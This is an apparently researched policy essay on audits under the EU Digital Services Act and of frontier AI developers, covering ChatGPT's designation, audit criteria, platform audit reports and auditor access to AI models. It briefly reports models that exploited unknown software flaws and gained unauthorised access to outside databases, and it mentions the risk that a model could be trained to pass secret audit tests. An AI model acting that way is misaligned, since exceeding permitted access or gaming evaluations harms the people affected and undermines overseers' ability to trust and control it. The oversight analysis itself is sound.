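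The assessment has to cover the same four categories of risk as any other designated service's. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest how these categories apply to a chatbot. OpenAI should examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, because this affects what millions of people learn about an election or an illness. It should also examine the effect on publishers, since the DSA lists media pluralism among the rights at stake and a reader who gets a full answer may never visit the newspaper it came from. The assessment should cover advertising too. OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users in August 2026, so it will have to assess a system only a few months old.

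Model updates will cause more trouble. OpenAI must make an extra assessment before it adds a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. On a social network, such features are fairly distinct, like a rewards programme or a new kind of feed, but a new model can change how ChatGPT answers every question without adding a visible feature. Slaughter and May (2026) expect risk assessment to be more dynamic for AI services than for traditional platforms, with little guidance to draw on. Replacing the model behind ChatGPT should normally count as a critical change, because it can alter the answers given to suicidal teenagers and voters alike, but a small correction to the same model usually should not.

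The first audit period starts in January 2027, and the auditor will have to decide whether OpenAI chose the right changes to assess during the year. The regulation's preamble covers "applications based on large-scale language models, such as chat functionalities". Under the preamble, auditors should begin with the company's own controls. If those controls are weak or inconclusive, auditors should combine several methods, including tests of the system in a simulated environment.

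The audit report is due by about January 2028, but the public may not be able to read it until about April 2028, two and a half years after OpenAI disclosed that it had passed the threshold. That is enough time for about eight major models at a rate of one every 110 days, an estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite.

#### The model or only the search function?

The declared user figure counts only search users, but many conversations involve no search, because the model can answer from what it learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries. If the DSA's strictest duties applied only to those queries, more than half would fall outside the risk assessment and the audit.

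Precedents support a narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its private messages. In January 2026, the Commission designated WhatsApp for its Channels feature, which broadcasts posts to followers. The AI Act's preamble also mentions chatbots that search the web but not those that answer without searching.

The wording of the DSA favours a broader reading. Article 34, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires an assessment of risks from the service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The Commission used almost the same words when it announced that it would gain powers to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system but consider the question unsettled. The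 Commission's investigation of Grok on X may help settle it, because that dispute is also partly about whether a chatbot is part of the service or related to it.

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that even ChatGPT without web access does a search engine's job, because it answers open-ended questions from a store of knowledge drawn from much of the internet. This is the weakest part of their case, because the definition of a search engine refers to searches of websites, and a model without web access doesn't search any.

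The broader reading can also be defended without that argument. Private messages and Channels on WhatsApp are separate functions with separate content, so an assessor can examine one and ignore the other. In ChatGPT, the same model writes the answer whether or not it searches, and the software can start a search in the middle of a conversation. An auditor who wanted to know how ChatGPT handles questions about self-harm could hardly test the model's behaviour only in answers that include links. The assessment should therefore at least cover the model wherever it writes search answers, including any general tendencies that affect them. Whether OpenAI must also assess conversations with no search at all will remain disputed until the Commission or a court decides.

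Users can set up versions of ChatGPT for particular tasks and share them. Lorente and Gardhouse consider these custom GPTs a feature of an online platform, and wanted the assessment to cover ChatGPT as both a platform and a search engine. The Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, so OpenAI's duties for custom GPTs also depend on how broadly "related systems" is interpreted.

#### Where the AI Act takes over

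OpenAI has duties under both laws, and the Commission enforces both. Four examples show how they divide the work:

- A user asks which parties are standing in an election, and ChatGPT searches the web. The DSA clearly applies.
- A user with suicidal thoughts talks to ChatGPT for hours without triggering a search. The DSA covers this only on the broader reading. Self-harm is also not one of the four risks that the AI code of practice always requires developers to assess.
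- A user asks for help in making a nerve agent. This falls under the AI Act and the code, which name chemical weapons. The DSA's category of public security might reach it too, but a DSA auditor is less likely to have the expertise to test it.
- OpenAI's staff use a new model internally before its release. The DSA's duties attach to the public service, so they don't reach this use. The Illinois law does, because the framework that the auditor checks has to address internal use.

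The second example is the most worrying, because people have already sued AI companies over such conversations. If the narrow reading of the DSA prevailed, the harm with the clearest record of victims could fall outside the audit requirements of both laws.

The AI Act's presumption in favour of models built into DSA-compliant services does not cover significant risks that the DSA leaves out, so it should help OpenAI little with the gravest dangers. A positive DSA audit of ChatGPT would give the Commission little evidence about loss of control over a model or its usefulness for hacking. The audit could spare OpenAI some duplicate work on subjects such as elections and discrimination, provided it had examined the model and not just the search results.

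### Should audits be compulsory before the methods are ready?

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a move from transparency to verification. Supporters of that move argue that self-reporting creates a conflict of interest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce such conflicts and bring in people with different expertise. Voluntary audits partly have the same problem, because a company that dislikes an auditor's questions can decline to renew the contract. A legal duty also prevents a careless developer from gaining an advantage by refusing an audit that its competitors accept.

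The same organisation says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most or how they would arise. This is the main reason for caution. A compulsory audit under those conditions could produce a reassuring document based on weak evidence, which the company could then show to customers, courts and regulators.

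The first DSA audits give this worry some support. The rules required an unusually thorough review, gave auditors broad access and were backed by a possible 6% fine, but the DSA Observatory found unjustified gaps in the reports and auditors who seemed reluctant to interpret the law. It also found little meaningful assessment of systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems.

The same reports also support the case for a mandate. Some disclosed the benchmarks that platforms used to judge their own compliance, which outsiders had not seen before. The reports also gave critics specific claims to challenge and the Commission a basis for asking more of the next round. Without a mandate, no published record would have shown that the method was weak. AI auditing could develop in the same way, as long as nobody treats early audit opinions as proof of safety.

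Singer and colleagues describe the choice of when to legislate as an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench policies that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Waiting has become riskier because some dangers are no longer hypothetical. Their report cites models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

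Another objection is the cost. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of one large platform's cost of complying with the DSA that range from $150 million, from the research arm of a technology industry association, to €260 million a year, from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. These figures cover all DSA duties, not only the audit. Costs on that scale would hurt a small AI company far more than a large one, but the Illinois law exempts small companies by setting a threshold of $500 million in revenue. The objection would be stronger against a law that required audits of every developer of a capable model.

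Specifying what is being audited resolves much of the disagreement. Auditors can check whether a filter was running, whether the company carried out the tests it had promised and who had access to the model's files without a mature science of AI evaluation. Ordinary auditors answer comparable questions in banks and hospitals. A law could require these checks now, and the contractor chats at Anthropic suggest they would find failures. To help assess whether a model is too dangerous to release, a law could require outsiders to run tests and publish their findings, including how hard they tried to bring out the dangerous capability, without yet requiring a verdict of pass or fail.

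Auditors in Illinois will check whether developers follow their own frameworks, starting in 2028. That leaves about 18 months after the law's signing to improve the audit methods and train the auditors. California's working groups could use the time to write standards, and the auditors hired under the White House accord could test them on real companies.

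## The standard the auditor judges against

An auditor can gather good evidence and still reach a useless conclusion if the standard is weak. Suppose a social network takes 60 hours to answer a user's complaint, and the law requires "timely" answers. The company passes if the auditor takes "timely" to mean within 72 hours and fails if the auditor takes it to mean within 24 hours.

Auditors call this standard the audit criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) defines them as the verifiable or observable conditions that a system must satisfy to comply with a law or standard. It recommends standardised, public criteria, because a verdict means little to readers who don't know what the auditor was looking for. An auditor also needs a materiality threshold, which sets how large a failure must be to change the conclusion. If the criteria require a platform to answer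 complaints by a deadline and it answers 97 of 100 on time, the auditor uses the threshold to decide whether the three late answers change the conclusion.

### Who sets the criteria for platforms

Some duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) need little interpretation, but others depend on open-ended words. For example, a platform must suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. The last phrase is especially hard to apply because the law sets no threshold for effectiveness, such as how much a platform must reduce the number of self-harm videos that teenagers see.

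The European Commission did not fill these gaps when it wrote the audit rules in 2023. The rules require the auditor to state criteria and a materiality threshold for each duty, and to base the criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor its own compliance. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) calls the lack of set criteria a significant departure from other regulated fields, where auditors typically apply established ones. It quotes Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, who warned that companies could provide the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework".

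Experts disagree about how much freedom this leaves the auditor. Anna Morandini, in the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, reads the rules as leaving auditors to define the criteria. The accounting firm Deloitte, which audited LinkedIn, reads them as basing the criteria on management's benchmarks, and notes that the final version of the rules removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own.

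The regulation's preamble gives Deloitte's reading some support. In it, the European Commission wants auditors to give a verdict of "positive with comments" when they find a company compliant "according to the benchmarks reported by the audited provider" but have remarks about those benchmarks. A platform that met its own 72-hour deadline could therefore still pass, even if its auditor thought 72 hours was too slow.

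The Commission held back because nobody had audited these duties before. Morandini quotes its view that a detailed and prescriptive approach would therefore be premature. The Commission hoped auditors would develop good practices that could later become common standards.

### "Management's definition"

For the DSA Observatory, Daniel Holznagel read most of the first round of audit reports, using EY's (Ernst & Young's) audits of Facebook and YouTube as his main examples. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in that round. Holznagel also criticised the auditors' limited testing, but the problem with criteria comes first, because an auditor has to decide what a duty requires before knowing what to test for.

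EY stated in its agreement with Meta (Facebook's owner) that it would not provide "opinions of legal interpretation". EY copied the text of each DSA provision into its report as the audit criteria. Where Meta had interpreted an unclear word, EY added Meta's reading under the label "management's definition". Holznagel found no place where EY substantively interpreted the DSA or explained why one of Meta's definitions was insufficient.

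EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) divides the work the same way. Google's management is responsible for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks", and EY expresses no opinion on Google's legal determinations. EY's procedures do include evaluating whether the requirements are appropriate, so it did not commit to accepting whatever Google proposed. EY also gave YouTube a negative overall opinion, which shows that a company can fail an audit even when it supplies the benchmarks. But EY warns that different acceptable benchmarks "can result in materially different measurements", so the company's choice of benchmark can change what the audit finds.

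The Facebook report did make Meta's choices public:

- Meta defines "timely" and "without undue delay" as 72 hours in the rule on handling users' complaints.
- It has no definition of "undue delay" in the rule on trusted flaggers, the organisations whose reports of illegal content must get priority.
- It starts to count a user as "frequently" posting manifestly illegal content at seven infringements in a year. The penalty is then a 24-hour geo-block, which restricts access in a particular region.

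That last definition sets the threshold at seven posts of manifestly illegal content in a year, so someone could post such content six times without reaching it. Holznagel calls the benchmark surprisingly friendly to infringers. No regulator has said what the right number is, but critics now have a specific number to challenge.

Other platforms supplied their own definitions of the same legal terms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compared them for recommender systems. One DSA provision requires the control for choosing between recommender options to be "directly and easily accessible":

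| Platform | Definition given to the auditor |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points |
| Pinterest | First shown as a pop-up and accessible with one click, then available in the settings |
| Snapchat | "Directly" means visible; "easily accessible" means available to all users |
| TikTok | "Directly" means reachable from the main part of the feed, or by an intuitive click-through; "easily accessible" is redacted |
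| YouTube and X | None |

Pinterest's definition is the easiest to check, because an auditor can count clicks. A control that every user had but few could find would meet Snapchat's definition of "easily accessible", although the requirement that it be visible partly makes up for this. Readers of TikTok's report cannot tell what standard the platform met.

An auditor can also miss a possible breach when the criteria are undefined. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a recommender option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram offered such an option but did not keep it on after users chose it. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Meta gave EY no definition for this duty, and EY checked that the option existed. If EY had first decided that the law requires an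 effective choice, it would have had to check whether the setting lasted.

*DSA Audits* (Annabell) found a similar pattern in audits of eight platforms' duty to let influencers declare paid content. Seven platforms had a button or similar tool, while X expected users to type a hashtag such as "#ad". The auditors passed all eight, and none proposed a threshold for when such a function is good enough. X's auditor recommended adding a proper label, but X declined, partly because the auditor had already found it compliant.

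That auditor was FTI Consulting, which in other respects set a better example. The DSA requires a platform's terms and conditions to be clear, plain, intelligible and unambiguous. FTI applied specific readability tests to X's terms and disclosed the benchmark it used, so other people could repeat the test or argue that X should meet a different score. These tests can miss ambiguity, since even a short, simple sentence can be ambiguous. Holznagel praises this part of FTI's work but notes that even FTI rarely stated its criteria, so readers often have to infer them from its conclusions.

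### Should auditors interpret the law?

Before the rules became final, Mazars (2023) told the Commission that auditors should not be responsible for defining the criteria, including materiality thresholds. It wanted the Commission or an independent body to set common criteria as soon as possible. Until then, it said, auditors would use the criteria provided by each company.

The firms' concern was partly about independence. Morandini reports that large auditors feared a "race to the bottom" if each firm wrote its own criteria. A firm with a demanding standard could lose clients to a more lenient firm, and the public could not compare the resulting reports. The Commission acknowledged these objections in the memorandum accompanying the *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023) and left open the possibility of standards later.

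Holznagel replies that auditors already have a criterion, the DSA itself. Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the law, which they cannot do without deciding what the law requires. On this view, the company's benchmarks can provide compatible ways of measuring something but cannot settle what a duty means. Otherwise the auditor would be assessing compliance with Meta's interpretation of the DSA. Auditors might disagree, as lower courts do, but Holznagel thinks their disagreements would help clarify what the duties mean.

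Holznagel has the better argument about the auditor's task. The audit firms are right that they can't make law, but interpreting a word for an audit doesn't bind anyone else, and the Commission and the courts can correct the interpretation. Mazars's interim solution also leaves the choice of standard to the party with the most to gain from a lenient one. Still, Holznagel may be too hard on auditors who relied on the company's benchmarks, because the preamble allows a positive verdict on that basis. The comparison with courts is also imperfect, because a higher court can settle disagreements between lower courts, while two audit firms may use different standards for years.

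The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes shared definitions for only the most important terms. The Commission, national regulators, platforms and civil society would identify those terms, and could draw on existing research into how people read disclosures and find settings. Shared definitions would give auditors the outside criteria they have requested without letting the companies decide what the law means.

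KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) expects the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors to become the main benchmark for platforms' duties towards children. Auditors have less guidance on systemic risk. KPMG found that 45% of conclusions on the basic duty to assess these risks were "positive with comments", compared with 15% across all obligations. It attributes this to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of the risk duties and sees a need for further guidance.

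### Reviewing the procedure or the result

Even with a clear definition, an auditor can review either procedure, meaning whether the company took the required steps, or substance, meaning whether its conclusions are sound. For example, X rated its residual risk from child sexual abuse material as "low". An auditor reviewing procedure would check that X followed each step of its scoring method, while an auditor reviewing substance would look for abuse material that the controls had missed and judge whether the rating was justified.

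Holznagel concluded that most auditors of systemic risk had mainly checked procedure. In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons for each probability and severity rating. Its report does not make clear whether EY questioned those criteria or reached its own view of the risks.

The audit rules also require auditors to judge substance, but Holznagel concedes that many of the rules' detailed instructions concern how the company did its work, which could encourage auditors to judge only that.

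Procedural review is useful, especially when the procedure includes checks that reduce harm. A reviewer who found that nobody had verified whether a filter was running would have identified a real danger. But a company can follow a poor method perfectly. Temu produced a risk assessment, but the Commission needed test purchases of chargers and toys to establish how badly Temu had underestimated the risk.

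### When an AI developer writes the criteria

The Illinois law on frontier AI takes "management's definition" much further by having auditors check a developer against its own safety framework. Under the DSA, Meta could define "timely", but the duty to handle complaints came from the law. In Illinois, the law sets the subjects a framework must address, and the developer decides most of what it promises about them. California's SB 53 also relies on companies' own documents. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

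The wording of the frameworks makes this harder. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve they examined used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. If a company says it "may consider" a pause, an auditor cannot fault it for continuing, and could hardly fault it for not considering one. Many developers also promised to develop safeguards without specifying what they would be. The researchers accept that such flexibility may be practical while the science is uncertain. They conclude that the frameworks, some of which have since changed, worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

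The researchers' own standard pairs an indicator of risk with an indicator of control, which suggests what an auditable promise would look like. A developer could promise, for example, that if a model scores above a stated level on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, its filters must block a stated share of dangerous requests in an independent test before release. An auditor could check both numbers. The developer would also have to explain why that share is high enough, because otherwise it could choose a share it already knew it could meet.

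Developers have promised outside reviews of different things. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework promised outside review only of "procedural compliance". Anthropic has since replaced that version, so its current promise may differ. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised independent model evaluations when they signed the EU's code of practice. These evaluations assess substance rather than procedure, but cover only the model. The White House accord's dated commitments do not specify the standard that external auditors should judge against.

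Some outside reviewers already assess more than procedure. METR found part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report inadequately supported, and did not need a numerical safety standard to do so. It judged whether the company's argument supported its claim. An auditor can apply this criterion even where experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but would miss a threshold that is too lenient if the company argues soundly that it meets it.

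### Who else could set the standard?

Lawmakers could write the criteria into statute, which would give every company the same rule and auditors a firm basis for a negative verdict. This suits requirements that can be defined precisely, such as deadlines for reporting incidents or a duty to test a model before using it internally. It suits dangerous capabilities less well, because a test that separates safe from dangerous models this year may be too easy for all models next year. Legislators who see this problem may choose open-ended words instead, which is how platforms' auditors came to have to interpret "reasonable, proportionate and effective". A law can delegate the details to a regulator, as the DSA does, but the regulator then has to write them.

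Technical standards are easier to revise, and specialists can write them. The DSA lets the Commission promote voluntary standards for audits, and California's SB 813 provides for working groups on standards for AI auditors. But a standard for conducting audits doesn't necessarily include criteria for judging the company. KPMG found that 17 of the 19 first-round platform audits used ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. ISAE 3000 did not define "timely" or "effective", and the platforms' definitions still differed. AI developers could likewise use the same audit standard but keep very different thresholds for biological weapons.

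Leaving the criteria to each auditor is the most flexible option and can work well, as FTI's readability tests show. It also exposes the auditor to pressure from the client. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X changed auditors after FTI's relatively critical first report. Other audit firms could conclude that X was punishing FTI, though the change does not prove it. A published method would help an auditor resist such pressure, because the auditor could point to rules that neither it nor the client had written. The decision tree by Sekwenz and colleagues, for example, requires the assessor to set an explicit materiality threshold for each category of risk.

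Auditors could also compare a company's definition with those of its competitors. The DSA's audit rules already require auditors to use other platforms' published audit reports when judging where an audit might go wrong. Comparing AI developers would quickly reveal whether one company's threshold for dangerous help was far higher than the others'. But it would not show whether even the strongest framework is good enough. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry's standards decline together.

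A workable arrangement for AI developers would have statute cover the duties that are already clear, a public body set and update minimum requirements for frameworks, and auditors judge whatever remained open. Each audit should give separate verdicts on whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate for the risks of its models. The DSA's "positive with comments" merges these questions, so a company can report a pass even when its auditor doubts the benchmark. With separate verdicts, a developer that followed a weak framework could not present the result as proof of safety. The auditor could also report whether the developer had respected a particular threshold while saying that nobody yet knows enough to judge the threshold itself.

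## What auditors inspect: documents, controls and access

Once auditors have settled on criteria, they need evidence of what the company does. In the first round of DSA audits, all the auditors except those of Wikipedia and X gathered this evidence under ISAE 3000, the standard for non-financial assurance work. Zornetta suggests that ISAE 3000 was popular because the big accounting firms already used it for other clients, and because it supplied rules on evidence and quality control that the European Commission's audit rules lacked.

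### Five techniques from financial auditing

Auditors working under ISAE 3000 use five techniques, as Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Checkbox*. An auditor checking whether a platform answers users' complaints could use all of them:

- **Inspection** means examining records, policies, code or settings. The auditor reads the complaints procedure and some closed complaints.
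- **Observation** means watching someone else carry out a process, such as a moderator deciding a complaint.
- **Inquiry** means asking people who know, usually managers.
- **Confirmation** means getting evidence directly from a third party. The auditor might ask users when they received an answer.
- **Re-performance** means carrying out the procedure independently. The auditor files a complaint and times the reply.

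Inquiry gives the auditor only the company's account, while re-performance gives the auditor a result of its own.

The techniques work well on financial controls. If two managers must approve every large payment, an auditor can read the rule, watch a payment go through and look for both signatures on past payments. The rule will probably work the same way next month unless somebody changes it. A recommender system, by contrast, keeps learning from what users do, and its engineers test changes on only some users. What an auditor sees on one account may not hold for another account, or for the same account a month later.

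EY's first audit of YouTube shows how auditors try to cover a whole period with evidence from particular days. For many duties, EY asked management whether anything significant had changed since its walkthrough, and management said no. That answer is enough for a web page with contact details, especially since EY looked at the page again at the end of the period. For a recommender system, where the answer alone would be weak evidence, EY also inspected code and performance dashboards.

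The DSA makes this harder by requiring reasonable assurance, which means the auditor has to state positively that the company complied. Under the lower standard of limited assurance, the auditor would report only that it found no sign of a material error. Zornetta notes that there are few precedents for applying such a high standard to something as hard to measure as a platform's systems.

### How auditors checked four social networks

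Solarova and colleagues, most of them at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava, examined how auditors used these techniques on algorithms. They compared four first-round reports (EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok) on three duties that an auditor cannot verify from documents alone. Two of the researchers read every report in full. For each of the 12 combinations of platform and duty, the team recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, admitted limits and conclusion.

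| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users choose and change how the platform recommends content | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | EY checked that the control was available and easy to reach | KPMG could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show no profiling-based advertisements to users known "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | EY examined a model that infers users' ages | EY accepted users' stated age as reasonable certainty | KPMG reached no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors |
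| Target no advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their health or politics | EY checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | EY noted that a contract made the data controller responsible for the data in a campaign | KPMG tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

EY's audit of YouTube examined recommender controls most thoroughly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which compared a wider set of audits, also thought that YouTube's audit assessed outcomes most robustly, while Facebook's appeared to be desk-based. But EY reported only that a user's choices "influence" the recommendations, not by how much. If a user switched off their watch history and one recommended video in twenty changed, that would count as influence. EY also found the controls directly and easily accessible, after looking at screenshots from Google and repeating the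 steps itself. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has since filed a complaint about the accessibility of YouTube's option for recommendations without profiling. The complaint doesn't prove that EY was wrong, and the interface may have changed since 2024, but the dispute shows that it is hard for an auditor to settle whether controls are "easily accessible" by clicking through the menus.

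To identify minors, YouTube uses a model that estimates age from signals such as a person's activity and how long they have had their account. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the model correctly separated minors from adults. Solarova and colleagues object that EY gave neither a validation method nor an accuracy figure, but their summary leaves out some of EY's better evidence. EY inspected the model's code and searched advertising logs to confirm that users classed as minors received no profiled advertisements. Under a related duty, it created a test account for a self-declared minor. The logs are good evidence about users whom YouTube had identified as minors, but not about a 15-year-old whom the model took for an adult. Readers would need the missing accuracy figure to know how many such users there were.

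Meta avoided the technical problem by showing no advertisements to users it had identified as minors from the age they gave. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 therefore counted as an adult with "reasonable certainty". The law gives Meta some protection here, because it does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor. But stated ages are poor evidence. In preliminary findings in April 2026, the Commission said that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 were using Instagram or Facebook, despite Meta's minimum age of 13 (Law Society of Ireland, *Meta ‘doing very little’ on age restrictions*). Those findings concern other duties, so they do not prove that EY's conclusion about advertising was wrong.

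The checks on sensitive data all looked for overt violations. An advertiser who could not select "diabetes" might reach many of the same people by selecting an interest in sugar-free baking, and neither a list of approved options nor a keyword filter would detect this. EY's evidence on Meta was the weakest of the three, because a contract assigns blame for misusing data but doesn't show whether anyone has misused it.

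#### Did honesty cost TikTok?

Solarova and colleagues noticed that the auditor that admitted the limits of its evidence reached less favorable conclusions. KPMG said it could not assess all the changes to TikTok's recommender systems, which made TikTok's result worse. YouTube and Meta received positive conclusions on minors, although their auditor faced comparable difficulties.

KPMG was right not to give a favourable conclusion without enough evidence. The confident conclusions in the other audits are the problem, because a platform may get a better result from an auditor who asks easier questions. However, the pattern comes from only four platforms, and TikTok was the only one KPMG audited, so the study cannot separate the effect of candour from differences between the two firms or the platforms. "Negative" may also be too strong a word for TikTok's results, since Zornetta counted 11 findings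 of partial compliance in the same audit and none of outright non-compliance.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They read only the public versions of the reports, without the confidential annexes that contain technical detail. They could not check whether the auditors did what they reported, and they interviewed no auditors. They cover four of the 19 first-round reports and leave out X, whose auditor was the most critical. The TikTok comparison on minors is weak because KPMG's missing conclusion concerned the general duty to protect minors, not the ban on profiled advertising. The researchers also advocate a rival method, which uses simulated users to test platforms from outside. They do not want it to replace traditional audits, which they consider essential for checking such things as security and governance.

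### No assurance on the algorithms

In its report on YouTube, EY explains that it examined only certain aspects of some of the platform's algorithmic systems. It adds that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. For these reasons, EY gives no opinion or assurance on how YouTube designs, runs and monitors these systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

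Daniel Holznagel, whose review for the DSA Observatory also criticised the auditors' criteria, calls this a "white flag". He argues that if an algorithm may not work as intended, the auditor has a reason to keep investigating. The audit rules leave a gap by requiring tests only where the auditor still has "reasonable doubts". Holznagel replies that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have given auditors plenty of reasons to doubt recommender systems, and that auditors are free to test even without such doubts.

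A more sympathetic reading of EY's statement is that an auditor who has checked whether one setting works should not appear to vouch for everything else YouTube's algorithms do. But some of the duties on which EY passed YouTube depend on how an algorithm works. If readers have no assurance about how the model that identifies minors works, it is hard to see how they can have reasonable assurance that YouTube keeps profiled advertisements away from minors. A narrower statement that listed which systems EY had and had not tested would have protected the firm without casting doubt on its conclusions.

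### The checkbox criticism

Critics call these checkbox audits because the auditor confirms that the company has a procedure and follows it. They argue, roughly, that a sound procedure makes a correct result likely in bookkeeping, but that a platform's results also depend on what an algorithm has learned and how millions of people respond to it. In their view, a favourable opinion on the procedure may therefore reassure regulators and the public without good reason.

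The first audits provide good evidence for the critics. The DSA Observatory found that all 19 reports relied on procedural checks when assessing systemic risk. EY's methods and conclusions for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in the areas Solarova and colleagues studied, although people use the two services differently.

Company records can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. TikTok gave accounts that had never posted a comment the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they saw. An auditor who checked only that every video came with an explanation would have passed the feature.

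KPMG reports that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the first and second rounds and that negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. This does not answer the criticism, because the platforms may have become safer or may have learned what paperwork an auditor wants. Responding to its 2025 audits, Google (2025) objects that a negative conclusion may concern only how a company documents its compliance, or a single isolated event. If so, an audit that concentrates on documents can be too harsh as well as too lenient.

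#### Why documents and controls still matter

As well as reading policies, the auditors ran tests. Zornetta found that they relied more on substantive testing (examining actual cases or results) than on testing controls (the procedures meant to make those results reliable). KPMG found much the same. Substantive testing is not necessarily independent, because the company often supplies the cases, and Zornetta found little testing that went beyond what platforms provided. Zornetta wanted more attention to controls, because correct results in a handful of cases do not show that the system will keep producing them.

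This work found that Facebook and Instagram had left restrictions on users' earnings out of the transparency reports that the DSA requires platforms to publish about their moderation, and that X had omitted the error rates of its automated moderation. Zornetta reports material inaccuracies in the disclosures of nearly every platform. Outsiders use these disclosures to judge the platforms, so correcting them matters even if it doesn't immediately make any feed safer.

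Records may also contain the most revealing evidence about harm. For *Measuring Risk*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute examined internal documents that showed how few TikTok users had switched on screen-time breaks. An auditor could not have found that figure by using the app, but one with a right to internal data could have asked for it.

The first auditors also had little time. The Commission adopted its audit rules nearly two months after the first audit period had begun. EY signed its contract for the YouTube audit on 20 February 2024, when nearly two-thirds of the period was over, and signed the report seven months later. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, X's auditor had to drop planned testing of the recommender system because it lacked the resources. It was reasonable for a first audit to rely heavily on documents under these conditions, but auditors have less reason to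 do so each year.

The criticism therefore applies most strongly to duties concerning an algorithm's effects on people, and least to duties concerning what a company recorded, published or switched on.

### What an auditor could see at an AI developer

DSA auditors have a legal right to inspect almost anything at the companies they audit. Anna Morandini, writing for the DSA Observatory, says that only the Commission's own access rivals theirs and that outside researchers get less. Companies can still dispute the details of this access. Google, for instance, has maintained that it should decide whether disclosing personal data to an auditor is necessary and proportionate. But the first DSA audits fell short mainly because of how auditors used their access. At AI developers, outsiders often still have to negotiate for access.

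*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues from more than 20 organisations, sets out what an auditor of an AI developer should be able to examine. Brundage and colleagues want this access to grow with the danger and with the confidence that the audit is supposed to give. Four kinds matter most:

- **The public interface.** The auditor puts questions to the model as a customer would. This shows how the finished product behaves, but when a filter blocks a dangerous question, the auditor cannot see what the model would have answered.
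- **Deeper access to the model.** The company might provide a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning or the internal calculations behind an answer, or let the auditor train the model further. A version without safeguards helps the auditor estimate how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.
- **Internal records.** These include test logs, incident reports, notes of meetings and accounts of how the company used its computing power. They can reveal an unfavourable test that the company left out of its report, or a model that it never mentioned.
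- **Staff interviews.** Employees can explain how the company really decided to release a model, and whether anyone objected.

The first two kinds concern the model, and the others concern the company. A platform auditor has to examine the same things, but an AI auditor has a greater need for deeper model access, because there may be no victims or complaints to reveal a danger hidden by the safeguards.

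Companies have good reason to be careful about access, because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, can run it without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company takeovers, where a small team reads a rival's secrets in a closed room and takes no part in business decisions. Auditors could likewise work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, since a company that sees them could train its model to pass. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a system that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

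If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, that is, to assume the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. Financial auditing has similar rules. Such a rule would give companies a reason to open their records, because withholding them would no longer be the safe choice.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor examines and therefore how much it must take on trust. The scale is meant to help readers distinguish between audits that reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence.

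| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor examines | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One AI system through a technical interface, with some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | One or more systems in greater depth, decision records, and staff from several departments | That the areas it sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving it |
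| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
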